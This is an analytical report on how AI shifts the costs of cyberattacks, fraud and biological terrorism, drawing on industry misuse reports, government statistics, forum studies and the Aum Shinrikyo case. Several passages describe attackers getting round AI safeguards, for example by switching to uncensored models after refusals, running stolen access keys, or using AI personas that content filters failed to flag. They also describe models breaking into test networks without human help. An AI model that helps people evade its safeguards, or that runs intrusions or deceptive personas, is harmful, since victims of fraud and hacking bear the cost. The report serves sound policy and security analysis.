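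Cheaper labour also makes more victims worth attacking. Suppose a break-in takes ten days of skilled work at $400 a day. It costs $4,000, so attacking a victim who would pay $3,000 loses money. If AI cuts the work to one day, the same attack makes a profit of $2,600. Conor Sherman of Sysdig told Axios that attackers were now going after targets they might once have left alone.

The activist is the best evidence that AI lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. Working alone, the activist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. That conclusion depends on how skilled the activist already was, which is hard to judge from a record of work done with AI. The two undergraduates weren't novices, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

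### An exploit that may never have worked

The AI-built exploit that Google reported in May 2026 came from well-known criminal groups planning a mass attack together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the exploit used a previously unreported flaw to get past the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google inferred that an AI model had helped because the code was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity rating. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its Gemini model.

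AI did the expert work of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Without AI, the groups could have bought an exploit or used one of the many published flaws, as other criminals do. They also still needed a valid password before they could use the exploit.

Google thinks it may have prevented an attack by discovering a zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes had probably interfered with the attack too. The case is good evidence that criminals wanted to build such an exploit and were able to, but not that it earned them anything.

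### What attackers' own logs contain

AI coding tools log the user's requests on the user's computer. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected many of these logs from attackers' machines. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes three main uses of the tools: writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and looking for software flaws, sometimes to claim the rewards companies pay for reporting them.

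Results depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. Novices produced tools that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while skilled attackers built sophisticated ones. Without AI, the novices would probably have used ready-made scripts, and the skilled attackers would have written similar programs more slowly.

This fits the forum study but seems to conflict with Anthropic's view of skill. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. But that score reflects what people asked for and the harm that might follow, while the Talos researchers looked at what people managed to build. A novice can make requests as alarming as an expert's but get much less out of the answers.

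The logs conflict more directly with the forum study on whether safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues concluded that they were working, but the Talos researchers found that most attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated tricks. When one attacker's model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did what was asked. Another attacker met resistance only after the model had built the tool.

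Each study may be right about the people it covers. Attackers who gave up after a few refusals leave little in the logs, while people whose requests succeeded have no reason to ask a forum for help. Being able to switch easily to an uncensored model does limit what one company can achieve by refusing, at least when that model is good enough for the task.

### Why spies and criminals have different thresholds

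The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, each group's existing aims should largely determine when it adopts AI.

A state agency can justify a larger switching cost because it expects to operate for longer. In the first section's example, a criminal who expected to last 8 weeks wouldn't spend 200 to gain 20 a week, but an agency planning to spy for two years would gain 2,080 from the same switch. Its staff also have little reason to fear arrest while they stay in their own country.

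Spies also have less choice of victim than criminals do. A criminal who can't get into one company can attack another, but a spy who wants a particular ministry's emails has to get into that ministry or one of its contacts. A large stock of exploits is therefore more valuable to a spy. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive AI prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, building a collection that would be impractical to manage without AI. The work-averse model predicts that one reliable exploit is usually enough for a criminal who attacks computers at random.

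But spies have more to lose from being noticed, because they may want to keep reading a target's emails for years, and an AI agent that sets off alarms could end that access. ShinyHunters affiliates needed only hours to get into one company and steal its data in bulk, so an alarm the next day would matter much less to them. The threshold for spies should therefore be lower when AI is expensive to set up, and higher when it is likely to attract attention.

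The Russian case fits this account. The group put effort into a system that checked whether security products recognised its tools and rebuilt any that were recognised. In terms of the work-averse model, each detection used to force attackers to do the upfront work of making a new tool. AI removed much of that work, which security companies have long relied on to slow attackers down.

The cases don't divide neatly, though. The Russian group also let AI run commands on victims' systems, and some ShinyHunters affiliates built their own elaborate automated systems. The difference in thresholds remains mostly a prediction, because there are so few cases and all were selected for being unusual.

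### What a $168 break-in changes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run, without human help and at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that there were 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

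The test was demanding in that the network's design had gone through a security review and the testers hadn't planted a way in, according to the full paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But it was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Progress had been very fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older and much less secure test network, and it succeeded in only three of its ten attempts, according to AISI.

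Low prices were not new. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists AISI's costs for an earlier test of fixed length, which ranged from about $85 for two Anthropic models down to $1.19 for an open-weight one. But a cheap attempt is worth little if it usually fails. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c / p

The important change in December was that p reached 100% on a hard network, though p could be much lower against a company that monitors its systems.

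A criminal would also compare this cost with that of the next-best option, which may be buying access from someone who has already broken in. If that access cost a hypothetical $500, AI at $168 an attempt would be cheaper only if more than about one attempt in three succeeded. If one attempt in 20 succeeded, each success would cost $3,360, and the 19 failures might alert the victims or the police.

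Breaking in is also only part of the work. If the criminal spends another $8,000 on sorting the stolen data, negotiating and laundering the money, replacing $500 of bought access with a $168 attack that always works cuts the total cost by only 4%. AI might reduce the other $8,000 as well, but AISI's test didn't measure that.

Some attackers already pay nothing for AI. The activist ran a campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. An attacker who uses a stolen key gives up what a buyer would have paid for it, but the price of a run was probably not what held these people back.

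Getting access to a strong model without safeguards may be a more serious obstacle. According to The Decoder's headline, open-weight models are about four months behind the best restricted ones in cyber performance. If that gap held, attackers could have an unrestricted equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra in the first half of 2027. But AISI warned that its comparison couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big improvements that began with Mythos Preview. It also noted that its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

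The $168 matters most to people who have no good alternative. A criminal who wants money can buy whatever access to companies is for sale. Someone with a grudge against one organisation may find nobody selling access to it and may lack the skill to break in alone, which would leave them choosing between spending $168 and not attacking.

### Reports from autumn 2026

British officials' public statements changed within a few weeks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months, although experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming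 months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

These statements are compatible because the first two concern all attacks and the last concerns only those that involve AI. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and the share using AI goes from 5% to 15%, AI-assisted attacks triple through substitution alone, while the total stays the same. Attacks may also have increased overall, but "a marked rise" isn't a count, so we can't use it to work out how much of the rise came from substitution and how much from additional attacks.

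The NCSC's account helps explain the timing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using ready-made frameworks that direct an AI model through an attack. The frameworks were originally designed for security testing, and attackers ran them on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the frameworks, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

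A ready-made framework makes it easier for attackers to switch to AI, much as renting made ransomware easier to adopt in the 2010s. In July, Axios had listed the barriers to criminal use of AI as restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics. The frameworks and cheap models weaken the first two. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that standard security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

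The agency also described the frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect. Defenders notice AI-assisted attacks more often than quiet manual ones, so they could overestimate AI's share of all attacks. If later frameworks are stealthier, the reported number could fall while actual use continues to grow.

### Use that nobody sees

In both the company records and the forum study, AI mostly does ordinary work such as programming, and people still handle the money. The two sources also conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different people and periods. The forum study drew heavily on beginners and on posts from 2025 and earlier, whereas the published company cases are the most serious that investigators found. Anthropic's cases run to August 2026, and the rise the NCSC reported began only in September.

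The organisations and researchers publishing these findings also have their own interests. Google, Cisco and Anthropic sell security products, AI or both, and an alarming case attracts attention. An AI company might also prefer not to publicise attacks that its safeguards missed. Academics who are critical of the industry may be quicker to accept that a technology has changed nothing. These interests affect which findings reach the public, but they don't make the individual findings false.

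The larger difficulty is that use nobody sees looks exactly like non-use. For a case to become public, someone has to notice the attack, recognise that AI was involved and decide to publish. If the chances of these are 50%, 20% and 50%, again with invented numbers, only 5% of cases become public. If d is that overall chance and attackers use a method n times, the chance that the public hears of no case at all is

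(1 − d)ⁿ

If each use has a 5% chance of becoming public (d = 5%), 20 uses would leave no public trace 36% of the time, and 60 uses only 5% of the time. The absence of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence against 60 uses but poor evidence against 20. For a careful group with d at 1%, even 60 uses would stay hidden 55% of the time. The formula assumes that uses are discovered independently. In practice, one discovery can expose a whole campaign, which makes it more likely that the same number of uses would leave no public trace.

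Recognising that an attacker used AI may be the weakest step. Google relied on the style of the code, which a careful criminal could have changed. AI companies can see how attackers use AI directly, but only on their own models. The analyst Aaron Walton said in Axios in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude or ChatGPT than open models, which needed more expertise and computing power. By November, the NCSC was naming cheap open models as a reason for the rise in attacks. People who run such models on their own computers leave no record with an AI company, so the number of banned accounts could fall even as more attackers use AI.

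## Deepfakes and cloned voices beside cheaper forms of fraud

People can report a fraud without knowing how the criminals carried it out, so fraud statistics cover many more cases than AI companies' records do. Some fraudsters now use deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people), cloned voices and AI-written messages. These tools compete with older methods, such as posing as an official on the phone, reusing a script that has worked before, or forcing trafficked workers to chat with victims all day.

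### AI's share of reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the center's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average loss was about $40,000 per AI-related complaint and $20,700 per complaint overall.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses related to AI | AI's share |
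|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (tricking companies into sending payments) | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Posing as government officials | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All reported crime | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

The FBI's figures for individual crimes don't quite add up to its totals, so the shares for each type are approximate.

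The FBI's count includes any complaint that refers to AI, which could make it too high. A victim might mention AI because a fake investment scheme promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the fraudsters used no AI. The FBI also counts the whole loss, even if AI played only a small part in the fraud.

On the other hand, many victims don't know that AI was involved. The FBI infers this from the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud, but the gap would look the same if most of these fraudsters didn't use AI. Interviews with former workers at scam compounds in Southeast Asia provide better evidence, since every worker asked about AI reported using it daily. The FBI blames criminal groups in that region for most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. If all of that fraud involved AI, it would account for more than a third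 of all reported losses. The FBI's 4.3% is therefore probably a large undercount of the fraud in which criminals used AI.

That still doesn't tell us how much money victims lost because of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters steal $100 million, $60 million of it through frauds that used AI. If AI increased the takings of those frauds by 20%, they would have brought in $50 million without it. AI would have been involved in 60% of the losses but added only $10 million. The FBI didn't track AI in 2024, so its figures can't show whether AI contributed to the 26% rise in total losses the following year.

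### When an ordinary voice is enough

In a family-emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and a cloned voice can make this more convincing. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to scams of this kind that involved AI. Scammers who offered fake technical support or posed as government officials took almost $3 billion, and complaints related to AI accounted for less than 1% of that.

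Scammers who pose as technicians or officials probably don't need voice cloning, because their victims have never heard the person before and any confident voice will work. Cloning helps only when the victim knows the person being imitated.

Fraudsters will pay for expensive methods that bring in enough money. The FBI received about 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collected gold or other valuables from the victim. Sending a courier costs more than making a phone call and risks an arrest, but these victims lost an average of $430,000, more than ten times the average loss in AI-related complaints.

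### Moving the money

*All the Pieces Matter!*, the study of the dark-web forum Dread, analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments made in nine of the forum's communities between February 2018 and January 2026. The researchers assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, then searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

| Stage | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
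| Technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extracting and laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

People do seem to talk about AI less in the last two stages, but their small share of mentions (8 of 1,102) exaggerates the difference. Those stages had less than 5% of all posts and comments, so we would expect only 52 mentions there if people had mentioned AI equally often everywhere. Much of the gap between 8 and 52 comes from the hacking community, which makes up the whole of the first stage. At the average rate for the three stages in between, the last two would have had about 25 mentions.

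The study also emphasises that AI first came up in the community about carrying out fraud 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the one about laundering after 27 months. The communities had three and five mentions in total, so those dates could easily be due to chance. Mentions also don't measure use, and people laundering money have good reasons to discuss it privately.

Posts about laundering attracted more replies than any others, with a median of four. The researchers suggest that this may be because each case is different and mistakes have serious consequences, or because the community is small. The first explanation would be consistent with laundering being a real bottleneck. A chatbot can write a persuasive message, but a criminal may still need bank accounts to receive the money and partners who won't steal it.

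A bottleneck limits how much AI can add elsewhere. If a group can persuade V victims a month and can collect and launder payments from M of them, the number of frauds it completes is

min(V, M)

Suppose a group can persuade 25 victims a month and handle payments from 30. If AI doubles the number the group can persuade to 50, completed frauds increase only from 25 to 30. The group could also use AI's help to gain more by choosing the richest 30 of the 50, but the payment limit still makes the number of persuasive messages a poor measure of how much money victims will lose.

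The authorities can also intervene at the payment stage without having to work out whether a voice or video was fake. Police and banks in Hong Kong identify people who seem to be sending money to scammers and persuade them to stop. According to the Hong Kong Government (2026), this scheme prevented 7,987 frauds and saved more than HK$780 million between May 2023 and March 2026.

### Forced labour in scam compounds

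Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run compounds where workers spend weeks befriending or courting strangers online so that the syndicates can steal the strangers' money through fake cryptocurrency investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were managers, money launderers and other senior or specialised staff.

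In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13% included the managers and specialists who persuaded victims to invest large sums and then laundered the proceeds. Much of the chatting followed a script, and one survivor recalled that workers "just had to copy and paste". A ready-made copy of a fake investment website cost little more than $200.

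The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Most also described using face-swapping software, which still needs a person in front of the camera, for short video calls. Fewer than 35% mentioned attempts at automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

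Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked workers still cost less than AI billed by usage. The workers are cheap because the syndicates hold them by force, threaten them when they miss targets and keep them in debt by overcharging for basic amenities.

Even where labour is too cheap to be worth replacing with AI, giving workers AI can still be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented costs, that a syndicate spends $10 a day on a worker who keeps 20 conversations going, or $0.50 for each. If AI could run a conversation alone for $0.80 a day, the syndicate would keep the worker. If a $2-a-day AI assistant let the same worker manage 30 conversations, each would cost $0.40, so the syndicate would pay for the assistant. It would replace the worker only if full automation cost less than $0.40 a conversation, or if police raids or other pressure raised the cost of a worker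 above $22 a day.

Gressel and colleagues expect both changes, since AI is getting cheaper and governments are trying to close the compounds. They also tested whether AI could do the job. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI system. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's.

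This doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced scammer. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and the human and AI partners recommended different apps. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. But the AI did well enough that poor conversation probably isn't what prevents the syndicates from automating.

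Safeguards don't seem to be the main obstacle either. The researchers tested content filters from three companies on 250 synthetic romance-scam conversations, and the filters didn't correctly identify any of them, because the messages looked friendly. The compounds are therefore unusually good evidence that a cheaper substitute can keep a capability from being fully used, since the insiders knew about AI, used it every day and could say why they hadn't gone further.

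Even if AI gets cheaper, syndicates might not automate the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums. Insiders said syndicates leave that stage to senior staff because a mistake could waste weeks of work.

### Dating apps where AI replaced most of the people

The fraud case in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report was much more automated. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

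The studio also recruited gig workers and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers made the apps look authentic by doing things that Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on video. Another AI model suggested replies for them to send. AI had replaced people in most conversations and assisted them in the rest.

| Task | Scam compounds, 2024–2025 | Dating apps, April 2026 |
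|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Workers with scripts and AI assistance | Mostly AI |
| Live video | Workers, often with face-swapping software | Gig workers |
| Getting the money | Senior staff persuade the victim to invest | Users buy credits to keep chatting |

Part of the explanation may be that the studio paid its workers for each task, so every conversation it automated saved money. Users also paid by buying credits in the app, so the studio didn't need a skilled person to talk each of them into a large transfer. If a persona made a mistake, the studio might lose one customer's small purchases, while a compound could lose somebody who was about to invest their savings. Like the low-margin schemes on cybercrime forums, the apps earned a little at a time from many people.

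But AI also became cheaper and better between the compound interviews and April 2026, which could explain much of the difference. Anthropic didn't publish the studio's costs or income, so we can't tell whether the compounds would now make the same choice.

### The Arup case

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, with an invitation to a video conference about confidential transactions. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that everyone else in the meeting was a deepfake, which the fraudsters had based on genuine online meetings. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. Kong's *'Everyone looked real'* put the total at US$25.6 million.

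The deepfake was only part of the fraud. The Hong Kong Government said police believed the criminals had recorded the conference in advance. China Daily (2024) reported that the criminals didn't interact with the employee during the meeting and sent further payment instructions by text message afterwards. They also needed the initial email and five accounts that could receive very large sums.

A fraudster choosing between a fake meeting and an ordinary email should pay for the meeting if

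(p₁ − p₀) × G > D

where p₁ is the chance of success with the fake meeting, p₀ is the chance with the email alone, G is the amount the fraudster could steal, and D is the extra cost of the meeting.

Suppose a fake meeting costs a fraudster $20,000 more than an email and increases the chance of success from 2% to 5% (the costs and chances here are invented). The meeting is worthwhile only if the fraudster could steal more than about $667,000. It would add $768,000 to the average takings for a prize as large as Arup's $25.6 million. But it would add only $3,690 for a prize of about $123,000, the average loss from business email compromise in the FBI's figures, so the fraudster would make more by sending only an email.

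Such cases were rare in Hong Kong, where police received only three reports of fraud using deepfakes between January and November 2024, according to the Hong Kong Government. Lo (2024), in *Hong Kong police reveal small rise in number of online scams*, reported 13,097 online frauds in the first five months of that year, with losses of HK$2.2 billion. If the police included the Arup case in those figures, it accounted for 9% of the money lost. Deepfakes can therefore add substantially to total losses even if very few fraudsters use them.

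Some deepfake frauds brought in much less. In May 2024, a similar fake meeting cost another company HK$4 million (about US$510,000). With the numbers in the example, that sum would not have justified the extra cost. Either the fake meeting was cheaper or more effective than the example assumes, or the criminals were hoping for more.

The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024) describes an even smaller case from 2023, in which a syndicate was suspected of using face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. If a lender checks the applicant's face, ordinary impersonation may not work at all. In the formula, p₀ would then be close to zero, so a deepfake could be profitable even when the sum is small.

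Criminals can also spread the cost over many victims, so a face-swapping system that is too expensive to use on one ordinary victim may be worth buying if a group can use it on hundreds. The largest of the three deepfake cases in 2024 was a dating and cryptocurrency scheme that deceived people across Asia and involved more than HK$360 million.

The FBI's figures are consistent with criminals using AI more often when more money is at stake. The average loss from business email compromise was about $224,000 in AI-related complaints, compared with $123,000 overall. But there were only 135 AI-related complaints, and some involved AI-written emails and no deepfake. Companies that lose more may also investigate more thoroughly, and so discover the use of AI more often. If deepfakes are becoming cheap enough for ordinary payment fraud, the number of AI-related complaints should rise and their average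 loss should fall towards the overall average.

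## Aum Shinrikyo and the rarity of biological attacks

Biological attacks are extremely rare, and most terrorists can do what they want without biological weapons, just as fraudsters can usually steal money without deepfakes. But guns and bombs are a poor substitute for biological weapons if the aim is to kill as many people as possible. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, adopted that aim in the early 1990s, and it had money, scientists and several years to work on it.

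### How Aum chose its weapons

Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, later took the name Shoko Asahara and predicted that the world would soon end. Asahara first told followers that they could prevent this, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

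Japanese police concentrated on the chemical attacks because those had killed people. So for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the group, some of them on death row, about both weapons programmes. The prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the researchers couldn't record them, and the head of the biological programme didn't take part. Much of the account therefore rests on a few people's memories.

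Aum committed its first murders without special weapons. In 1989 members strangled a follower who wanted to leave, and later killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990 Aum put up 25 candidates for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won only 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. Danzig and colleagues report that he had already decided to treat defeat as a divine sign to go ahead with a plan of destruction. After the election, he ordered senior followers to obtain a biological weapon.

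Aum also bought assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. But rifles couldn't bring about the end of the world, so its leaders looked for something that might, including uranium in Australia and designs for earthquake machines.

Between 1990 and 1993, Aum repeatedly tried to make and spread biological agents. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves didn't fall ill. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like Aum waste their time.

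Secrecy was one cause of the failure. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle did most of the important work, which made leaks less likely but cut the programme off from people with the right skills. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma. Aum's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a programme, but it also gave control to people who were badly placed to judge the quality of the work. The scientific leaders had studied subjects such as physics, medicine and virology but lacked practical experience of what they were attempting.

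The police also unknowingly disrupted Aum's weapons work. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police hadn't discovered.

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks several of Aum's problems would each have prevented a successful attack, so fixing only one would not have been enough.

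Aum had also been developing chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. Danzig explained in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while the chemical work was closer to what a trained chemist already knew. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people, and about 6,000 needed hospital treatment.

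Aum's chemical weapons were a substitute for biological ones, but they fell far short of what Asahara wanted. Aum never produced chemical weapons at the planned scale, although Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, later told Danzig and colleagues that it would have done so within a few more years. The researchers take the long series of failures as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed. The failures also show that a rich and determined group can spend years on biological weapons without hurting anyone.

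### Guns and bombs in the record

Few other attackers have even tried. The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland built from news reports and other public sources, contains 181,691 attacks from 1970 to 2017. Their main weapons were:

| Main weapon | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 92,426 | 50.9% |
| Firearms | 58,524 | 32.2% |
| Fire | 11,135 | 6.1% |
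| Knives and other hand-held weapons | 3,655 | 2.0% |
| Chemical | 321 | 0.18% |
| Biological | 35 | 0.02% |
| Radiological | 14 | 0.01% |
| Other or unknown | 15,581 | 8.6% |

About one attack in 5,200 was biological. The number of separate plots is smaller, because the database can count letters sent to several places as several attacks. It also has no data for 1993, a year when Aum was trying to carry out biological attacks.

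The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman argued in *Inside Terrorism* (1998) that terrorist groups are conservative about methods because they need their attacks to succeed. Guns and bombs are familiar and usually work well enough. Brian Jenkins, of the research organisation RAND, had offered a different explanation in 1975, that terrorists wanted a large audience more than a large number of deaths. He later accepted that some groups wanted both.

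Dass found that imitation is common among terrorist groups, which would reinforce the pattern. A group choosing a method can study thousands of bombings that achieved something, but hardly any biological attacks. The shift in methods that Enders and Sandler found after airports introduced screening was also from one familiar method to another.

Attackers have begun to use AI, but in the cases police have described, they used it to prepare conventional attacks. Las Vegas police said a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT while planning the attack. US investigators said a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had used an AI chatbot. MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief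 lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

These cases resemble those in cybercrime, where most attackers used AI to do familiar things faster. We can't tell from these cases whether the chatbots made any difference, since people carried out similar attacks long before chatbots existed.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known efforts of their kind outside governments.

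The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in mailing the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, he had none of Aum's main problems. He had decades of relevant experience and legitimate access to a laboratory, and he didn't need to recruit anyone or explain the work to an impatient leader. That would mean one trained insider did more harm with a biological agent than a group with thousands of members and millions of dollars.

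The case also suggests that someone can have a reason to choose biological weapons without wanting mass death. Investigators suggested that Ivins feared for the future of an anthrax vaccine programme and hoped that an attack would revive support for it, which a shooting wouldn't have done. The notes in the letters either named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, warnings that someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would probably have left out.

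An earlier attack also had a limited aim. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in an Oregon town, though nobody died. This was part of a plan to make people too ill to vote in a local election without realising that anyone had attacked them, which guns could not have achieved.

### When there is no substitute

Making biological weapons easier to obtain would change little for most attackers, because they could already do what they wanted by other means. This argument is much weaker for people who want to kill more people than any gun or bomb could.

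Suppose two attackers each value a successful biological attack at 12, in arbitrary units, and would have to spend 2 on any attempt. One also wants publicity and values a shooting at 10 after its costs. The other wants only mass death and sees no value in a shooting. They decide as follows:

| Chance that a biological attack works | Expected value after costs | Attacker who values a shooting at 10 | Attacker who wants only mass death |
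|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | Carries out a shooting | Does nothing |
| 50% | 4 | Carries out a shooting | Attempts a biological attack |

When the chance of success is 10%, neither person attempts a biological attack. The one who wants publicity commits a shooting instead, which is recorded in the terrorism statistics, and the other doesn't appear in them at all. A researcher who studied only past attacks would conclude that attackers prefer guns and miss the person whose behaviour is about to change.

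Some people in this position will try even at poor odds, as Aum did. Lowering the barrier would make their attempts more likely to succeed without changing their choice of weapon.

Conventional methods can kill thousands, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 showed, so only someone who wants to kill even more has no substitute for biological weapons. That aim conflicts with what most terrorist groups want, such as territory, supporters or a change of policy. An apocalyptic group has fewer reasons to hold back, but it still needs members who will go along with the plan. Aum secured its members' cooperation by isolating them and gradually involving them in worse crimes. Danzig and colleagues found no open resistance among Aum's leaders when the group moved from conventional weapons to biological and chemical ones.

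### What so few events can tell us

No terrorist has yet killed thousands of people with a biological weapon. To see how much this reveals, suppose that such attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year. The chance of none in t years is

e^(−rt)

If the rate were 10% a year, the chance of seeing no such attack in the 56 years from 1970 through 2025 would be only 0.4%, so we can be fairly confident that the rate was lower. At 1% a year the chance would be 57%, and at 0.1% it would be 95%. The record therefore can't reliably distinguish between one attack a century and one every thousand years, although the first rate would cause ten times as many deaths on average.

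This calculation assumes that the rate was constant throughout the period. A prediction based on it also assumes that the rate will stay the same in future, and people disagree about whether AI will change it.

The rate is the number of people who try each year, multiplied by their chance of success. Very different combinations can produce the same history. In the two invented cases below, mass-casualty attacks happen once every 500 years on average, until a new technology raises the chance of success to 50%:

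| | Many willing attackers, high barrier | Few willing attackers, low barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2 a year | 1 every 50 years |
| Chance of success before | 0.1% | 10% |
| Attacks before | 1 every 500 years | 1 every 500 years |
| Attacks after | 1 a year | 1 every 100 years |

The past looks equally quiet in both cases, but the future is a hundred times more dangerous in one of them. We can't tell which case we are in by counting successful attacks. Counting attempts would help, but failed attempts are easy to miss. Danzig and colleagues found that before the Tokyo subway attack, Aum had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets. The authorities did not notice the 1990 attacks. In 1993 police took samples after neighbours complained about a smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. An observer relying on public information in early 1995 would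 have counted none of these attempts.

With so few cases, the details of each are more informative than the total. Aum's history suggests that an attacker has to overcome several obstacles, so removing one can help less than making all of them easier. A group with a one-in-ten chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles has a one-in-10,000 chance of overcoming them all. Removing one obstacle raises this to one in 1,000, but a tool that gave the group a one-in-two chance at each of the four would raise it to one in 16.

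AI might help attackers with both expertise and secrecy. Aum had to choose between keeping its work secret and recruiting people with the right skills, but a group that could get expert advice from an AI system wouldn't need to tell another person about its plan. The group would still need practical skill, and it would have to trust that the AI company wasn't watching. Researchers have begun to use laboratory trials to measure how much AI helps with practical work.

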